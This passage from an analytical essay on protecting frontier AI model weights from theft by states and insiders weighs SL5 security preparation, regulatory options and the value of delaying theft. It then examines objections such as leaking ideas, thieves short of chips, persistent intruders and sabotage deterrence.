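Some security tools make work easier. Brundage's example is single sign-on, which lets staff use one secure login for many services. He expects other tools to get cheaper with practice, and wants governments and philanthropists to fund two kinds in particular:

- **Confidential computing**, which protects data inside a processor while the processor is using it. In early 2025 it didn't yet work at the scale of the largest models.
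- **Open designs for secure interfaces**, which would let employees use and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible projects. Confidential computing came fourth for importance, partnerships that combine public and private money sixth, and tamper-resistant hardware modules for weights eighth. Some of the researchers work for a company that sells security assessments and could gain from the recommendations. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

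### Preparing years ahead

Buildings, chips and vetted staff take years to arrange. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. The SL5 draft therefore starts with the requirements that take longest. It is meant to let American laboratories reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

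Hardware features take years to develop, so a developer has to persuade chip makers to add security protections long before it needs them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of their protection, and commercial security designs generally don't address physical attacks.

Preparation shortens the time between recognising a threat and being ready for it. Dean expects the move from SL3 to SL5 to take 12 months. If the theft rate stayed at 7% a month until the new defences were complete, the chance of a theft would be 57% over those 12 months, or 34% if the move took six. Preparing would also let the developer put off the strictest rules until it needed them, avoiding years of slowdown.

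Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a two-to-three-year national programme led by the White House and involving the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. Government researchers would work on safer software and tamper-resistant hardware, and agencies would help screen staff. The government would also build small pilot data centres that could run models but not train them from scratch. A model found to be dangerous after training could be moved there in an emergency. Full-scale secure sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

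Nevo argues that developing these tools doesn't slow AI progress, because nobody has to use them until a model needs them. That is mostly right, though the work takes money and security engineers that the companies could use elsewhere. The bigger difficulty is deciding when to start using the tools. Moving research to an isolated network within six months would be disruptive, and the need would probably arise when research was accelerating and each month of lead mattered most.

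A company could keep postponing the decision. GovAI reports a similar problem with Anthropic's earlier policy, under which reaching a new capability threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached one. But Painter also sees a benefit in such thresholds, because managers who know that security could one day delay their next model hire more security staff in advance.

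### What governments could require

Nevo argues that companies left alone will spend too little on security because they bear only part of the harm from a theft, and because a company that invests heavily puts itself at a disadvantage unless its competitors do the same. A rule that covers all companies would remove that disadvantage.

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They used these to develop four options for AI.

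| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally binding standards for all developers of high-risk models | High, including against states | High | Heavy |
| Security conditions for selling AI to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Voluntary cooperation with the government | Low | Low | Light |

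The researchers are giving their judgements here, not measurements, and they don't recommend one option for every case. Binding standards may be justified if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and a lighter approach may be enough if the risks are more moderate.

The case against strict requirements is that they could hold back innovation, keep small companies out of the market and weaken the United States against foreign competitors. Painter's 30-person company shows how small companies could be kept out. Mitch and colleagues' answer is to match the rules to each company's risk and resources. But a small company with a dangerous model needs protection as much as a large one does, so it may need help with security more than an exemption.

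The objection about foreign competition is harder to answer, because a national rule would stop American companies from losing ground to one another but not to Chinese companies, which wouldn't have to follow it. If the rule slowed every American company by 10% for a year, the country would still lose about 1.2 months of lead. The break-even test therefore also applies to a national rule, though the country can give up more lead than a single company can because its lead is longer. A rule that required traffic limits for the few most capable models would pass the test much more easily than one that compartmented every company's research.

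Government agencies have begun work on common standards. NIST (2026) held a workshop with talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a CAISI framework for data centres. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft that Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published in July, adapts security methods from scientific supercomputing to AI data centres. Supercomputer operators also have to protect very large, fast machines without slowing them much, so their experience is probably more relevant than experience with ordinary office networks.

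## Arguments that delay buys little

Even cheap security is a poor investment if the delay it provides is worthless. Six arguments suggest that the delay is worthless, and some are strong.

### Ideas leak, and they outlast the weights

One argument is that a developer's methods are more useful to a thief than its weights, because methods can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, while a stolen model goes out of date within months. On this view, delaying the theft of weights achieves little because the methods will leak anyway.

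The best support comes from RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). It lists 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights, the unpublished techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Six are specific to insights, and most of the six involve people or screens, such as coaxing details out of an employee in conversation, learning from former staff or reading over someone's shoulder. The 20 experts consulted for the report worried most about human sources. They also thought that even amateurs could use several of the routes, including exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

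Valuable ideas are often small. According to the experts, the attention mechanism behind modern language models is the kind of idea that could leak in a chat at a party. Dean sets his standard for secrets at one kilobyte a month, which is a tenth of the ten most important kilobytes of recent research, compared with two terabytes for the weights. He calls this a roughly million-fold difference, but his figures give two billion. He thinks a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to steal important ideas.

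Protecting ideas from a strong state would also disrupt research much more than protecting weights would. RAND proposes five levels of protection for insights, one for each of the same five classes of attacker. The first two are ordinary good practice, and the third divides sensitive research into formal compartments. The fourth restricts foreign travel and allows remote work only from approved places. The fifth bans remote work on the protected ideas, may require staff to live on site, and bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The last rule is especially hard on AI researchers because they often need to combine ideas from several areas.

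Brundage concedes most of this but replies that ideas are valuable only because people use them on computing hardware, which is relatively easy to govern, and because they lead to better weights or better ways of using weights. Most of that hardware runs models rather than training them, so it still matters who has the best weights.

Rough arithmetic supports him. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms roughly triple the effect of a given amount of computing power every year, so seven months of new ideas have about the same effect as 1.9 times as many chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that each doubling of computing power is worth about 3.25 months, so a thief who stole all those ideas would get about three months closer to the owner. A copy of the newest weights would close the whole seven-month gap, but only until the owner's next model.

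If ideas leaked constantly at that rate, the lead would fall from seven months to four. A three-month delay in a single theft of the weights would then save about 9 point-months instead of 19, so the leaks would roughly halve the value of delay.

But the measured lead of about seven months already reflects the ideas rivals steal, buy or overhear today, so leaks are a reason to value delay less only if they get worse. Brundage's reply is weaker against a rival with plenty of chips, such as another rich American company.

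A developer could partly measure how quickly its ideas spread by listing its best unpublished methods from two years ago and checking when each one first appeared in a rival's papers or models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some ideas to give an advantage for weeks and others for years. If most of its ideas spread within weeks, strict secrecy about methods would be a waste of effort. The developer could still protect its weights, and the RAND framework allows a higher security level for weights than for ideas.

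### Too few chips to use the copy

A thief with far fewer chips than the owner can run far fewer copies of a stolen model, so both the theft and delaying it matter less. Banerjee makes a narrow version of this argument, that a state such as Russia couldn't profit from selling access to a stolen model. Parrack's estimate that an American laboratory would still do research 1.9 times as fast after a theft supports a broader version.

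How strong the argument is depends on what the thief wants to do. In the next table, which uses invented figures, the owner can run 160,000 copies of the model, the state has a sixteenth of the owner's computing power, and the small group can run 100 copies.

| Use | Copies needed | Share a state with 10,000 copies can cover | Share a group with 100 copies can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with one weapon or attack | 10 | All | All |
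| Searching for software flaws | 1,000 | All | 10% |
| Automating a leading laboratory's research | 50,000 | 20% | 0.2% |
| Serving a national economy | 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.01% |

Running a single copy takes little hardware. A 3.6-terabyte model fits in the memory of 26 of Nvidia's H200 chips, or four standard servers, and compression can reduce that number. At RAND's 2024 figure of under half a cent per thousand tokens, 100 million tokens would cost about $500. Even if a newer model cost 20 times as much to run, the total would be about $10,000.

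Missing documentation is unlikely to stop the thief either. A commenter in the forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* points out that the stolen file will at least list the model's blocks of numbers and their sizes, and probably their names too.

By the earlier formula, a shortage of chips also makes stealing more attractive, because an immediate theft is worth twice as much to a rival that improves at half the owner's speed. If the same shortage halves the use the rival can make of the copy, the two effects cancel. A three-month delay then saves about 11 point-months instead of 19, which is still more than half.

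Many developers already test whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. They could narrow the disagreement by repeating those tests with only the computing power that a criminal group or a small state is likely to have. If the model still shows dangerous abilities, a thief's shortage of chips is not a reason to worry less about theft.

### The intruder who stays

The first break-in may take a year, but an intruder who stays inside can then steal each later model in the time it takes to copy it, so the developer has delayed only the first theft. Brundage says it will take years just to understand how thoroughly attackers have penetrated American infrastructure, which suggests that finding them all is hard. Dean reports that polls at security workshops showed strong agreement that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030.

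Take an intruder who gets every model after one month, while the owner would otherwise lead by seven. The intruder's best model is always seven points better than it would have been, so each month inside is worth seven point-months. The benefit therefore depends on how much of the time the thief has access. If the thief breaks in at a rate of h per month and the developer throws it out at a rate of e, the thief's long-run share of time inside is

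h/(h + e).

| Average time before eviction | Thief breaks in at 15% a month | 7% a month | 3% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 14 months | 68% | 49% | 30% |
| 6 months | 47% | 30% | 15% |
| 2 months | 23% | 12% | 6% |

If the developer never evicts intruders, better protection against break-ins makes no difference in the long run. The second row assumes that an intruder goes undiscovered for 14 months, as the SolarWinds attackers did. At a break-in rate of 7%, that intruder would have access about half the time, and the developer's lead would average about four months. Evicting intruders after two months on average would raise the lead to more than six months. These figures ignore the copies that the thief keeps after losing access.

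Eviction is difficult because a capable intruder usually has several ways back in. The developer has to rebuild the affected machines from clean software and replace every password and key at the same time. If it does this in stages, the intruder can use a surviving entry point to recover the others.

Routine rebuilding also works against undetected intruders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend replacing hardware at fixed intervals, inspecting sensitive devices thoroughly and giving administrators special access only when they need it. They also recommend compulsory holidays and rotating duties, because a colleague who takes over someone's job may see what that person was hiding.

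Shorter access lists can remove human sources in the same way. Dean assumes that 0.5% of the staff with access to important secrets are working for the other side, roughly the rate he gives for the Manhattan Project. At that rate, a list of 200 people has a 63% chance of including at least one spy, and a list of 100 has a 39% chance. In his scenario, the last spy loses access when the company cuts its list from 200 to 100.

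None of this works well against a state that controls one of the developer's suppliers. A returning intruder also knows the layout of the network. Developers could measure how much rebuilding helps by hiring a team to hide test programs in their systems and counting how many survive the next rebuild.

### One theft at the decisive moment

Average delay may matter less than security during a few particular weeks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that the first state to achieve "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs without humans, might leap far ahead of its rivals. Amodei has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". If so, one theft at the start of such a recursion could matter more than all the earlier ones.

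The next table compares three defences over two years, two months of which are decisive. All the rates are invented.

| Theft rate in ordinary months | Theft rate in the two decisive months | Chance of theft over two years | Chance of theft in the decisive months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 5.0% a month | 70% | 10% |
| 1.8% | 40% a month | 70% | 55% |
| 5.4% | 0.5% a month | 70% | 1% |

A developer that looks only at the two-year total would rate these defences equally. The second pattern is plausible because, just after a breakthrough, a company may copy the model to new machines and give more people access to it while states send their best teams to steal it.

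Delay is still valuable in this situation, and probably more so than usual. If research runs ten times as fast as before, a copy that takes two months to complete is 20 months of ordinary progress out of date when it is finished. Critics and supporters of deterrence disagree about how long such a period would last. Hendrycks and Khoja report that David Abecassis suggests days to weeks, but they say most projections run from months to years. A traffic limit that makes copying take 90 days would outlast a period of days to weeks, but a period of months to years would give the thief time for several attempts.

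A single theft wouldn't necessarily let the thief keep up with the model's owner. If the owner progressed 1.9 times as fast as the thief, the factor Parrack gives, it would make about 11 months' worth of progress while the thief made six. But the thief could keep up with comparable computing power or by stealing later models, and a single theft is enough if the thief needs only one dangerous ability.

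The decisive weeks are hard to recognise in advance. The SL5 draft allows six months between the decision to adopt its rules and their taking effect, so the developer has to decide long before those weeks begin. It also can't adopt the rules too often. If strict rules slow research by 20% for six months each time, two false alarms would use up about a third of a seven-month lead.

METR's study of Anthropic is the closest thing to an early warning so far, but it covers only one company. Regular measurements at every leading laboratory would show whether AI is speeding up research steadily or sharply, and how much warning developers can expect.

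### Protection that invites sabotage

A defence that works too well could be dangerous. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival states to deter one another by threatening sabotage. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways to sabotage a rival's AI projects, escalating from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip supplies. It suggests that a standoff based on such threats may arise by default. Precedents include the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. The standoff would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's projects.

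Strong security removes rivals' ability to disrupt AI projects or steal their models. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of doing either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest only on the threat of missile strikes and be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore regard security against superpowers as implausible and provocative, though they want strong security against terrorists and insiders.

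Critics doubt that MAIM would work:

- Peter Wildeford, who set out his objections in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and Oscar Delaney question whether either side could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. They also doubt that governments would have the foresight to act.
- Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged, so the threat may not deter it.
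- Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that countries can't observe one another's progress as reliably as MAIM requires.
- MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, from a research institute that wants a halt to frontier AI development, points to a key assumption behind using force to stop dangerous AI. There must be a stage of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt before anyone builds a system smarter than humans.

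Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of months could become overwhelming once AI does the research, and that intelligence agencies spy on rivals and prepare attacks even when little is at stake. They agree with Arnold that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but argue that this is true of any race for superintelligence. A state that ignored the threats would still have to spend resources protecting its project.

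The fear of sabotage and the case for protecting a lead both assume that a lead could become decisive. If Wildeford and Delaney are right that it couldn't, rivals have little reason to attack, but the lead is also worth less. If it could, a government can't count on its rivals to accept being shut out.

Delaying theft is less provocative than preventing it permanently, because a rival that expects to have a comparable model in several months has less reason to risk a war. A developer can also protect its weights without hiding what its models can do. It can limit outgoing traffic and still publish test results or admit inspectors, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves propose AI-assisted inspections of data centres. The objection is therefore much stronger against complete secrecy than against weight security.

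All of this rests on historical analogies. Better evidence would come from how governments react when a rival moves AI research into isolated sites, and from whether they say in advance what they would treat as a threat.

### A convenient excuse

If delay counts as success, a company can describe almost any theft as a partial success. It can also claim a delay it hasn't achieved, because a successful theft may never come to light. Brundage notes that a company may suffer no financial or reputational harm from a hack the public never hears about, so it has little reason to test its own claims rigorously.

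At a theft rate of 7% a month, the chance of a theft within a year is 57%. A year without an alarm lowers that estimate by an amount that depends on the share of thefts the developer would notice. If it would notice only one theft in ten, the chance that the weights have already been stolen is still 54%. The chance is 40% if it would notice half of all thefts, and 12% if it would notice nine in ten.

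A company that claims its security will delay theft should make the claim precise enough to be proved wrong. For example, it could say that it expects a 95% chance of keeping a model from criminals and ordinary insiders for 12 months, and let outside testers try to disprove it.

Publishing an expected delay can also make a company's planning more honest. The critic who dismissed Greenblatt's two-year standard wanted more effort put into limiting the harm after a theft, but doubted that companies would do this, because they would first have to admit that their defences would probably fail. A company that publishes an expected delay has already admitted this, and can plan for when the delay ends.

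Developers can improve their chances of noticing a theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest "canary traps", in which a company plants false information. If each team gets a different false detail, the company can trace a leaked document to its source. Neither canary traps nor Banerjee's secret passphrase would expose a state that keeps the stolen copy on its own isolated computers.

Nobody will be able to confirm an estimate of how long security would delay the strongest states, so a developer shouldn't rely on one where a mistake would be disastrous. For instance, if its new model finds flaws in hospital equipment, the developer should warn the makers immediately instead of assuming it has six months before the model is stolen.

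### Sorting the objections

| Effect | Objections | When they are strongest |
|---|---|---|
| They lower the value of delay | Leaking ideas, too few chips, lasting access | The leaks get worse, the thief needs many copies, or the developer never evicts intruders |
| They move its value to certain moments | One decisive theft | AI speeds up research sharply |
| They challenge the goal itself | Sabotage, false confidence | The developer aims for complete secrecy, or makes claims that nobody can test |

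The objections in the first row can compound. Suppose leaked ideas cut the lead to four months and a chip shortage halves what the thief can do with a copy. A three-month delay in a single theft then saves about 4 point-months instead of 19.

This changes if the thief has lasting access and takes every model. Slowing each theft from one month to four then saves 42 point-months a year, whether the lead is seven months or four. The shortage of chips would still halve that saving, but the leaking ideas wouldn't reduce it. A developer that expects its ideas to leak should therefore prioritize measures that slow every theft, such as limits on outgoing traffic, over those that delay only the first break-in.
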